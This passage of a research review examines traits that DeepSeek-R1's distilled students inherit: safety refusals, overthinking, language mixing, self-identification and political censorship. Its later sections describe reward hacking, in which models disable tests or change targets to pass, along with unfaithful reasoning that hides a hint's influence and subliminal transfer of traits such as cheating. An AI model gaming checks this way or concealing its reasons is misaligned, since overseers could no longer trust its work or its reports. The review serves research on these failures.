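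The students lost little reasoning ability. The largest drop on MATH-500 was 3.1 points, for the Llama 8B student, and programming scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points. The 14B student gained 5.0 points on graduate-level science questions. A dataset about one-sixteenth the size of the original 800,000 samples was enough to change how the students handled risky questions while preserving most of their ability.

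This is good evidence that a student of R1 is not permanently unsafe, but it does little to identify where the weakness came from. Fine-tuning on good examples could improve refusals whether the cause was the teacher's RL, the long traces, or a base model that had never learned to refuse properly.

The test also has gaps. The repair data covered some of the same subjects as the test. The test also measures refusals only on risky questions, so a model that had become too cautious with harmless ones would not lose points. This is a concern because Kini and colleagues' distilled models refused many harmless moral questions. Finally, the scores don't show whether the repaired students would withstand jailbreak prompts, where R1 differed most from V3.

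The repair may not survive later training either. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that a user who fine-tunes a repaired student on new mathematics traces could unintentionally weaken its refusals again. Developers would need to repeat the safety tests after each round of fine-tuning, even on harmless data. They could also mix traces that end in a reasoned refusal into the mathematics data from the start, so that the student has examples of careful reasoning that doesn't lead to an answer.

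## Long answers, mixed languages, self-description and political refusals

R1's students can reason at great length about an easy question, switch languages mid-trace, and introduce themselves as DeepSeek-R1. R1 is well known for refusing to discuss subjects that are politically sensitive in China, but its students rarely refuse. The teacher's RL explains the length of the students' answers better than it explains their other habits.

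### Why the teacher's answers grew

R1-Zero's answers became longer throughout its RL. DeepSeek interprets this as the model learning to solve problems by thinking for longer. Rewarding correct answers would favor longer reasoning if it solves more problems, but two features of the training may also have added length.

A low limit on answer length discourages long reasoning, because a trace that reaches the limit before giving an answer can't earn the reward for a correct one. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and its answer length and performance both jumped. The jump therefore partly reflects a setting that DeepSeek chose. The higher limit could have affected the students only through the cold-start traces, because their main teacher, Dev2, had a limit of 32,768 tokens.

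The other is the loss itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the usual form of GRPO is biased because it divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. Every token in answer $i$ then has the weight

$$w_i=\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

where $A_i$ is the answer's advantage and $|o_i|$ its number of tokens. In a group of 16 answers with four right, the weights would be:

| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token, 1,000 tokens | Weight per token, 10,000 tokens |
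|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | 1.73 | 0.00173 | 0.000173 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.00058 | −0.000058 |

Each token of the long wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty, so training favors long answers among the wrong ones. Among right answers, it favors short ones. A model can't choose an answer's length based on whether the answer will turn out to be right, but it may learn to write at length on hard problems, where most of its answers are wrong.

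Liu, Chen and colleagues corrected the loss by removing the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. With this version, wrong answers did not keep getting longer, and the model reasoned as well as before. They also found the division by length in several popular open-source implementations of PPO, so the bias may affect models trained without GRPO.

Their experiments show that the loss can lengthen answers, but don't establish that it lengthened R1's. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* divides by the number of answers in the group, not by their length, so the bias would be absent if DeepSeek used the formula as printed. Before training the students, DeepSeek also discarded Dev2's wrong answers, where the bias would be most visible.

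### From long traces to overthinking

The students' mathematics samples averaged about 6,100 tokens. There is good evidence that students copy the length of their training traces. For example, Qwen3-8B's reasoning about chemistry became far shorter after Aneesh and colleagues trained it on concise traces. The students' answers are therefore long mainly because their training traces were long, and the best-documented reason for that is RL.

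It is less clear where overthinking, or long reasoning about questions that don't need it, comes from. R1 certainly overthinks. In an example from *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025), R1 used 619 tokens to add 1 and 2, although 17 would have been enough. It counted apples, then fingers, then steps along a number line. In *SortBench* (2025), R1 sometimes looked for an equation to describe a list of numbers that it only had to sort. The outputs that the researchers could not parse had by far the longest reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that each problem has a best length of reasoning, beyond which R1's performance declines, and that R1 can't regulate how long it thinks.

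A reward for correct answers doesn't prevent long answers to easy questions. If all 16 answers to an easy sum are right, each has an advantage of zero, whether it takes 17 tokens or 619. A habit of rechecking that helps with hard problems can therefore spread to easy ones without lowering the reward.

DeepSeek tried to keep easy answers short by having V3 write brief cold-start traces for simple sums. One example it gave V3 to imitate was "what is 1 plus 2", with three sentences of reasoning, yet the finished R1 wrote 619 tokens in response to almost the same question. The short traces may have reached R1 only through Dev2's answers. One transcript can't establish what happened, but RL may have undone the brevity that DeepSeek had taught Dev1.

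*Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) tested the 1.5B and 7B Qwen students on a simple choice task about the similarity of three terms, with a limit of 2,000 tokens per answer. The 1.5B student failed to make a valid choice in 22% of cases and the 7B student in 7%, and both apparently got stuck in reasoning loops. The limit was strict for models trained on much longer traces, and the researchers note that a different sampling temperature might reduce the failures.

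Both students learned from the same 800,000 samples, so the teacher alone can't explain why the smaller one failed three times as often. The smaller model was probably less able to end its reasoning. The decoding method also has an effect, as DeepSeek found that long-output reasoning models repeat themselves more under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

### Mixed languages and the language reward

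R1-Zero sometimes combined English and Chinese in one trace. DeepSeek's explanation is that V3-Base learned mostly from text in these two languages and that R1-Zero's RL had no reward for keeping to one. DeepSeek added such a reward when it trained Dev2:

$$r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

A 1,000-word English trace that includes 50 Chinese words receives a language reward of 0.95. The loss of 0.05 is small compared with the reward of 1 for a correct answer, but GRPO compares answers within a group. If all 16 answers are correct and properly formatted, their rewards differ only because of language, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the difference.

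DeepSeek tested the reward by applying RL to the distilled 7B Qwen student with and without it. Without the reward, the student's language became steadily less consistent. With it, consistency stayed stable, while mathematics scores were about the same and programming scores fell slightly. This is strong evidence that RL for correct answers can increase language mixing, since the only intended difference was the reward.

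Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) suggest why in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. They found that mixing increased across successive RL checkpoints of a small model. Among answers to the same question, those that mixed languages did better than those in one language, so GRPO reinforced them.

But mixing doesn't always help. When the researchers forced QwQ-32B-Preview to reason only in Chinese, its accuracy fell by 5.6 points on Chinese versions of MATH-500 problems but rose on questions from China's college entrance examination. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that frequent switching tended to accompany wrong answers, while a more even mix of languages tended to accompany right ones. RL for correctness could therefore encourage some kinds of mixing and discourage others.

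### Why students still mix languages

DeepSeek removed traces with mixed languages from the students' data, yet the students still switch. Li, Xin and colleagues measured this on the 500 MATH-500 problems in Chinese, ignoring mathematical notation:

| Model | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens between switches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 14.8% | 1.98 | 668 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8.8% | 0.36 | 1,987 |
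| R1's Qwen 32B student | 21.2% | 1.94 | 1,292 |
| R1's Llama 8B student | 23.6% | 2.46 | 1,129 |
| R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 7,049 |
| R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 688 |

The 32B student switched languages on more problems than its base model did, but it averaged about the same number of switches per problem and wrote nearly twice as many tokens between switches. Its longer answers may have given it more opportunities to switch. The switches were also short, with only 0.24% of the student's tokens in a language other than the prompt's, compared with 1.42% for the base model. A filter could easily miss a single English term in a long Chinese trace, and DeepSeek doesn't report how strict its filter was.

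On the English versions of the problems, R1 and both students never switched languages. This fits a preference for reasoning in English, which is common in models trained on a lot of English text.

R1-Zero's low rate of language mixing contradicts DeepSeek's account, in which R1-Zero was the model with the mixing problem. Li, Xin and colleagues suggest that their use of greedy decoding may explain the discrepancy. They also call their conclusion about RL preliminary, because most of the models they compared also differed in other training stages.

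Mixing is more noticeable when the question is in a language other than English or Chinese. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, gave logic puzzles in six languages to three students and their starting models. They identified the language of each line of reasoning and calculated the entropy of the resulting proportions,

$$H=-\sum_{\ell}p_\ell\log p_\ell$$

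where $p_\ell$ is the proportion of language $\ell$. Reasoning in a single language gives an entropy of 0, and an even spread over several languages gives a high one. The table shows the starting model's value first and the student's second:

| Student | English | Chinese | French | Arabic | Average of six languages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 14B | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.10 → 0.11 | 0.32 → 0.59 | 0.07 → 0.06 | 0.10 → 0.18 |
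| Qwen 32B | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.26 → 0.09 | 0.25 → 0.64 | 0.25 → 0.39 | 0.17 → 0.26 |
| Llama 70B | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.07 → 0.12 | 0.12 → 0.43 | 0.08 → 0.51 | 0.07 → 0.23 |

Distillation raised the average in all three students but barely changed it for English prompts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the students' data was mostly English and Chinese, which agrees with DeepSeek's description of the mathematics and general samples. A student trained on long reasoning in only two languages is likely to switch to them when a puzzle is in Arabic. Removing mixed-language traces doesn't help, because it adds no examples of reasoning in Arabic.

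The measure may overstate mixing within individual traces. Wang and colleagues describe averaging the proportions across a dataset. If they calculated entropy from that average, a student that wrote half its traces only in French and half only in English would score high without mixing languages in any of them.

Switching can also help the students. When Wang and colleagues restricted three students to the Latin alphabet while reasoning about Hindi puzzles, accuracy rose by between 44% and 115%. When the researchers decoded the 70B student's intermediate layers into their most likely next tokens, Latin script dominated, and Hindi script appeared only in the last layers. Earlier studies had found that other Llama models also tend to work through English, so Llama's pretraining probably contributes to the preference for Latin script.

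R1's language mixing averaged 0.15 on the same puzzles, lower than that of any of the three students, so the students did not simply copy its level. For prompts outside English and Chinese, the languages of the samples and the student's pretraining explain the mixing better than the teacher's RL does. Training a student on the same questions with traces in many languages would test this directly.

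### What the students call themselves

Language models sometimes name the wrong company when someone asks who built them. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls this identity confusion and gives the example of Google's Gemini-Pro, which identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named a developer other than their own. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek, four named Anthropic, and some named more than one. *STEMMA* (2026) found that most false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

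There seems to be no published count of how often R1's six students make false claims about who built them, so the evidence comes mainly from their training data. Such claims could have come from web text. V3-Base's pretraining pages included many answers by OpenAI's models, and training on a page where an assistant says OpenAI built it makes a model more likely to give that answer. The students' own base models were also trained on web text and could have picked up the claims before distillation. Gemini-Pro's answer fits this explanation, since Chinese web pages probably contain more of Wenxin's replies than English ones do.

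The supervised data would have pushed the students toward naming DeepSeek when describing themselves. The general samples, some reused from V3's SFT data, include examples about the model itself, which DeepSeek calls "self-cognition" data. An example in *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) suggests that these samples had an effect. One of R1's students began its reasoning with a greeting, wrongly introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1, correctly named DeepSeek as its developer and referred the user to the official documentation.

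Such formulaic text probably came from a supervised sample. It is unlikely to have come from the student's pretraining, because the Qwen2.5 and Llama models that DeepSeek started from came out before R1. The name "DeepSeek-R1" suggests that DeepSeek rewrote V3's samples or added new ones, since the original samples would presumably have contained V3's name.

RL is an unlikely source for either kind of claim. The RL that shaped the students' reasoning traces rewarded correct solutions and consistent language, and a model can solve a mathematics problem without information about who built it. This argument is reasonable but indirect, and a better test would be to ask each student and its starting model the same neutral question in several languages. The 70B student would be especially informative because Meta had already trained its starting model as an assistant. Its answer would show whether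 that earlier training survived distillation, in which case it would name Meta, or was replaced by the new samples, in which case it would name DeepSeek.

A question that tests how a model identifies itself should not mention any company. Naseh and colleagues published a trace in which Alibaba's QwQ-32B took "Deepseek" in a user's query as a likely reference to itself. The model may have learned the name in training, or it may have inferred it from the conversation.

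### Political refusals in R1 and V3

Studies of R1's political refusals need to separate the model from the service that runs it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) sent R1 646 prompts on politically sensitive subjects through DeepSeek's own interface, and the service blocked some of them with an error message. The model didn't write that message, so a student could not learn it from traces.

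Naseh and colleagues studied the openly released models instead. They collected questions about sensitive subjects from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, then removed any that one of three other models flagged as unsafe. This left questions that are sensitive in China but not harmful in the usual sense. They then kept 10,030 English prompts that R1 would not properly answer.

R1 gave a set statement praising or defending China's position in 97.3% of cases and refused outright in the rest, leaving its reasoning empty every time. The prompts were chosen so that R1's censorship rate on them would be 100%, but R1 also censored new questions. When the researchers wrote 30 for each of 96 subjects, R1 censored all 30 on 66 of the subjects.

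V3 answered 13.4% of the 10,030 prompts with a set statement or a refusal. The gap between the two models must come from post-training, as with unsafe answers, because they share a base model.

### Two families of students

The same prompts produced almost no political refusals in the students:

| Model | Developer of the starting model | Set statements and refusals |
|---|---|---:|
| Qwen 1.5B student | Alibaba | 0.26% |
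| Qwen 7B student | Alibaba | 0.29% |
| Qwen 14B student | Alibaba | 0.29% |
| Qwen 32B student | Alibaba | 0.30% |
| Llama 8B student | Meta | 0.25% |
| Llama 70B student | Meta | 0.15% |

These rates amount to between 15 and 30 prompts per student. Neither family refused often, as both would have if the students had inherited R1's behavior. The Qwen students also didn't refuse much more than the Llama students, as they would have if Qwen's Chinese origin were responsible. Naseh and colleagues did not test the students' starting models, but QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Qwen's developers, clearly refused only 13 of the prompts. Qwen's own training therefore doesn't seem to produce many such refusals in English.

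The few refusals that remain seem to come from DeepSeek's data. Most were about the Tiananmen Square massacre, which also accounted for most of V3's outright refusals. One student introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 and immediately gave the same stock apology as R1. Naseh and colleagues think that a few censored samples may have been in the distillation data.

They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. Adding ten of these answers led the model to censor its responses to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and adding 30 raised that to 95.5%. Its scores on mathematics and science tests changed little, but the censorship spread to other political subjects, and the model began to skip its reasoning on some unrelated science questions.

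Students can therefore learn political refusals from SFT without any RL of their own. R1's students almost never refuse political questions, which suggests that their data contained few refusals. Thirty samples made up about 3% of the small dataset, but the same share of R1's 800,000 samples would be about 24,000, so a few dozen censored answers there could have had much less effect.

### Where R1's political refusals may have begun

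Dev3, the checkpoint just before R1's final RL stage, learned from the same 800,000 samples as the students. If those samples contained few political refusals, Dev3 probably refused rarely too, and the final RL stage is the most likely cause of R1's refusals. That stage included a harmlessness reward from a model trained on 106,000 prompts whose answers were labeled safe or unsafe under DeepSeek's guidelines. DeepSeek doesn't report whether the guidelines covered political subjects. If they did, RL could have turned an occasional stock reply into R1's usual response on those subjects.

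But R1's censored replies look more like imitations of examples than behavior learned through trial and error. They skip the reasoning and often recite official language, so DeepSeek may have added supervised data that it did not describe. The starting models also differ, so Dev3 might have refused more often than the students even after the same training. Testing Dev3 would settle much of this, but it has not been released.

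If the final RL stage did produce the refusals, R1's students did not inherit them, because that stage came too late to affect the students' data.

The Llama 70B student could apparently state political restrictions even though it seldom followed them in Naseh and colleagues' test. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) extracted lists of forbidden subjects from this student, including the policies of the Chinese government and anything that might damage China's image. Meta is unlikely to have taught its model these rules, so they probably came from DeepSeek's samples.

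That test also counted only refusals and stock statements, so it would have missed answers that omitted an important event or gave a slanted account of it. The students received the prompts only in English. R1 censored 99.6% of the prompts in Chinese translation but only 61.2% in Farsi, so the students might also refuse more often in Chinese, and the differences between the Qwen and Llama families could be larger there too.

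## Cheating, unstated reasons and traits that do not show in the text

DeepSeek kept a reasoning trace for training its student models if the final answer was right and the text was readable. A fault in the teacher can get past both checks. A trace may reach the right answer by a shortcut or leave out what decided the answer, and under some conditions it can pass on a preference that no reader could find in the text.

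### Reward hacking and the filter for correct answers

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *DeepSeek-R1* documents one case, in which the helpfulness reward rose while programming performance got worse. R1's final RL stage used that reward, so the students can't have picked up this fault from the traces. They could have picked up a similar habit indirectly from V3, which supplied many of the general samples, if V3's own RL had taught it to write whatever a reward model scores highly.

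Rewards based on fixed rules have flaws too, because they check only the answer or the test results. A filter that applies the same check afterwards will miss whatever fooled the reward. Suppose a teacher solves a problem properly in a share $c$ of its attempts and passes the check by a shortcut in a share $h$. Among the traces that survive the filter, the share containing the shortcut is

$$\frac{h}{h+c}$$

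On an easy problem with $c=0.9$ and $h=0.01$, about 1% of surviving traces contain the shortcut. On a hard problem with $c=0.02$ and $h=0.10$, 83% do. If the teacher can't solve the problem at all, every surviving trace contains the shortcut.

R1's data could have included mild forms of cheating. A trace can use a formula guessed from the first few cases, without justifying it, and still end in an answer that matches the reference. V3 may have caught some of these traces where it judged the reasoning as well as the answer.

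Tiwari and colleagues give a harmless example of what a correctness check misses. One saved answer contained the correct result, that someone who needs 45 minutes to paint a wall can paint a fifth of it in 9 minutes, followed by an irrelevant discussion of spelling. For programming problems, their check ran only the code block, but the student was also fine-tuned on all the text around it.

### Cheating that reappears under RL

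*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which cheating is easy to measure. The model has to combine several numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its expression in one file, and a second file contains the test. Because the model can edit both files, it can cheat by changing the target or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The researchers used a separate exact check, which played no part in training, to find out whether the expression was correct.

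The teacher was o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The dataset started with about 16,000 of its answers, with summaries of its reasoning, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, passed by cheating.

Students fine-tuned on this data hardly ever cheated at first, so a developer testing them then would have found almost nothing wrong. Khalifa and colleagues then trained them by RL, with the flawed test as the main reward. Most began to cheat within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96% of problems. Of eight models given the same RL without first learning from o4-mini, only two learned to cheat, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of them. Susceptibility also depended on the student, since Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to cheat even after fine-tuning on the same data.

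The method of cheating also suggests that the student learned it from the teacher. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the test, which was one of o4-mini's tricks. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through RL alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. The two models differ in size, so this comparison isn't conclusive. Datasets of 2,000 traces each, in which only the share of hacks varied, provide better evidence that the hacks were responsible. Students trained on data with 10% or 20% hacks started cheating sooner under RL than those trained with 5%.

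R1's students had no RL of their own. If the traces they were trained on contained hacks, the students could seem honest until someone trained them with an exploitable reward. Other developers have already trained some of them with RL, producing models such as Polaris-7B.

*Countdown-Code* shows that a student can inherit cheating from a reasoning model, but not that the teacher learned it from RL. The teacher, o4-mini, has no public earlier checkpoints, so outside researchers can't test whether it cheated before RL. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct would make a better teacher because researchers have versions from before RL and from after it learned to cheat during RL. They could collect passing answers from both versions and fine-tune a separate copy of the same student on each set.

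A teacher that learns to cheat may change in other ways. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), rewarding hacks during RL made models behave worse on separate tests of misalignment, while training on tasks without the loophole reduced the problem. The study did not include distilled students.

Researchers can also teach cheating directly. School of Reward Hacks, a dataset by Taylor and colleagues (2025), has 1,073 tasks, of which 100 involve programming, according to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026). Each prompt names a grading measure that is easy to exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) pairs each prompt with one answer that exploits the measure and one honest answer. Fine-tuning one student on the exploitative answers and another on the honest ones would separate the effect of the hacks from that of the tasks. But the cheating is visible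 in these examples, so the experiment would provide little evidence about what students can inherit from traces that look sound.

### Testing whether a model admits using a hint

A trace is faithful if it states what actually influenced the answer. Nobody can read a model's full reasons from its weights, so Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted a reason themselves. The test works as follows:

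1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again with an added hint, such as a professor's opinion or a line of data that appears to give the answer.
3. The researchers keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the reasoning admits that the hint made a difference.

The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches that the model admits. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found rates of 39% for R1 and 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

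Young repeated the test with more explicit hints and got 74.8% for R1. Scoring the same answers a different way gave 94.8%. Rates should therefore be compared only between models that were given the same test and scored the same way.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, made such a comparison. When a professor's opinion changed the answer, R1 admitted it 59% of the time and V3 only 7%. The table shows admission rates for several hints, with QwQ-32B-Preview as a second reasoning model:

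| Hint | R1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 47% | 13% |
| A black square beside the "right" option | 25% | 17% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 34% | 16% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 6% | 10% | 0% |

Some of the unadmitted switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. Models changed their answers 1% to 5% of the time through chance or small differences in the prompt, while the hints typically changed 10% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers.

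### Does RL make a teacher more candid?

As with unsafe answers, the gap between R1 and V3 must come from post-training, but the comparison can't show whether RL caused it. Post-training may have made R1 more candid or V3 less candid.

Chua and Evans favor an explanation based on the rewards used to train both kinds of model. R1's main rewards depended on the final answer, so they did not penalize admissions of doubt or outside influence in the trace. Chat models usually learn from reward models that score the whole response, and these may give a confident explanation a higher score than one that acknowledges following a professor's suggestion. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a reward model, it gave higher scores to the responses that concealed the hint. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the reward models that developers used.

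Chen and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of RL by examining how it changed faithfulness. According to Young, outcome-based RL improved faithfulness modestly, but the gains soon leveled off. When RL taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, so RL can make a model rely on hints that it rarely discloses.

Faithfulness also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Planted hints are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them and found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, though not entirely faithful.

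### How R1's students use their reasoning

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested three of R1's students on commonsense, logic and science questions. They asked each model for its answer before it reasoned, then tracked its confidence in the final answer after every step. On average, the students changed their initial answer in 65% of cases. Instruction-tuned models did so in 25%, and two reasoning models trained by RL, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, in 24%.

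The students therefore seem to depend on the written reasoning more than the RL-trained models do. They also started out less certain, so the reasoning had more room to affect their answers.

When a hint changed an RL-trained model's answer, the model was usually confident in the hinted answer from the start. In R1's Qwen 7B and Llama 8B students, confidence in that answer often rose during the reasoning, even when the reasoning included no mention of the hint's influence. Such a trace contains an argument that led to the answer, but leaves out how the hint helped shape that argument. Showing that a model depends on its trace therefore does not show that the trace is faithful.

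Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that the students rely on their reasoning because they learned from worked procedures and had no RL on human preferences afterwards. The study doesn't test this explanation, and it can't show what the teacher's RL contributed, because every student's teacher had been through RL. To measure that contribution, researchers would need to give the hint test to two sets of students, one distilled from a teacher before its RL and the other from the same teacher after it.

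The training data may have taught the students little about admitting that they used a hint, since ordinary mathematics problems seldom suggest an answer. If a problem did contain a misleading hint, the correctness filter would discard traces that followed it and keep those that resisted it. If the hint was right, the filter would keep traces that followed it whether or not they mentioned it, so it would not favor candor.

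### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a teacher can pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait, and named this subliminal learning. In their best-known example (described by Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026, in *Beyond Owls*), a prompt tells a teacher that it loves owls, and the teacher then writes sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers also comes to prefer owls, provided that both models started from the same base. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the effect also occurs with computer code and survives filtering.

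A simple calculation suggests why the starting model matters. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights, and a small change $\Delta$ to the teacher's weights produces the trait. On an input $x$, their outputs then differ by about $J(x)\Delta$, where $J(x)$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, its weights change by

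$$\delta=\eta\,J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J(x)\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. A student that learns to continue number sequences like the teacher may therefore move toward the teacher in other respects. If the student starts from different weights, the two outputs differ for many other reasons and the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation covers only small changes, and a student that has moved toward its teacher does not necessarily show the trait.

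The transfer seems to depend on relatively few tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a study in which most of the effect disappeared once researchers excluded the rare tokens on which teachers with different traits would disagree. The paper also notes that a student of an owl-loving teacher may have picked up only the concept of owls, not the preference for them.

### Hidden skills and hidden cheating

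Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more complex traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. They trained a Qwen3.6 model to count letters, had it answer unrelated instructions, and removed anything about counting or spelling from its answers. A student fine-tuned on the remaining text improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%. When training changed only the attention weights in both models, the student reached 59.8%. A student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions did not improve.

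They also tested whether students pick up cheating at chess from a teacher. The teacher was a Qwen3.6 model with a steering vector, a fixed addition to its internal activity that made it cheat in nearly every game. It wrote number sequences, and students learned from its probabilities for each next token. The students then tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Control students, which learned from the original model or from models with random steering vectors, cheated in at most 7.3% of games.

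A student can learn more from a teacher's probabilities than from its text alone. In another experiment, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text could explain 38% of the variation in those outputs, while one trained only on the text could explain none, although it did learn the correct answer format. R1's students had only text, so the letter-counting result is more relevant to them than the chess result.

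Subliminal learning may also depend on the fine-tuning method. These experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to that method. DeepSeek's training settings for the students do not mention LoRA. If the title is right, R1's students had little exposure to subliminal learning for that reason alone.

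Text that passes a filter may still differ visibly from other text. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) compared filtered records of computer tasks from a teacher with an unsafe trait and from its base model. A simple classifier based on word counts separated the two sets perfectly. The teacher's plans averaged about 9 to 14 words, compared with about 65 for the base model, and always began with a command. Students still acquired the unsafe trait, even though the teacher's visible actions were less consequential than the base model's and merely copying them should have made a student more cautious.

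### What this predicts for R1 and Qwen3

R1's Qwen and Llama students had different base models from their main teacher, Dev2, so subliminal learning should have carried little or nothing from Dev2 to them. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and Dubiński and colleagues found none from Qwen3.6 to Nvidia's Nemotron. The Nemotron student scored 9.5% at counting letters, about the same as its control's 9.3%, although direct training raised the same model's score to 80.9%.

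Dev3, the checkpoint that became R1, did share Dev2's base model, so any hidden trait in Dev2 would be more likely to reach R1 than to reach the six released students. A shared starting model also seems to help ability pass from teacher to student, so developers who choose a closely related teacher for that reason may increase the risk of hidden transfer.

It is less clear whether hidden traits can pass between large and small Qwen3 models. Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-8B probably saw much of the same pretraining text, but they differ in size, so they can't have started from the same weights. On a strict reading of the condition, hidden traits should not pass between them. But the failed transfers involved models from different developers, so they don't settle what happens between models this closely related. Qwen3-8B also learned from its teacher's probabilities, which could pass on a preference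 openly whenever the training questions touched on it.

Tang and Yen's experiment is a reason not to rely too much on this condition. Their Qwen2.5-7B student took on attitudes to risk from Qwen3-32B teachers, despite the different base model. A different base model protects a student only from signals that depend on shared weights, and the teachers' science answers may have expressed the attitudes through wording or emphasis that another model family could also learn from.

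Researchers installed all the traits in these teacher-student experiments by prompting, fine-tuning or steering, not by RL with verifiable rewards. The method used for the chess teacher comes closest to such RL, since an automatic search chose the steering vector to maximize a reward, but that reward explicitly favored cheating as well as winning.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* studies RL as the means of transfer. A judge model with a hidden preference scored another model's answers during GRPO, and that model picked up the preference through the scores alone. The study detected no transfer when the judge came from a different base model. Dev2's RL used rules to score answers, so there was no judge whose preferences could pass to Dev2 in this way.
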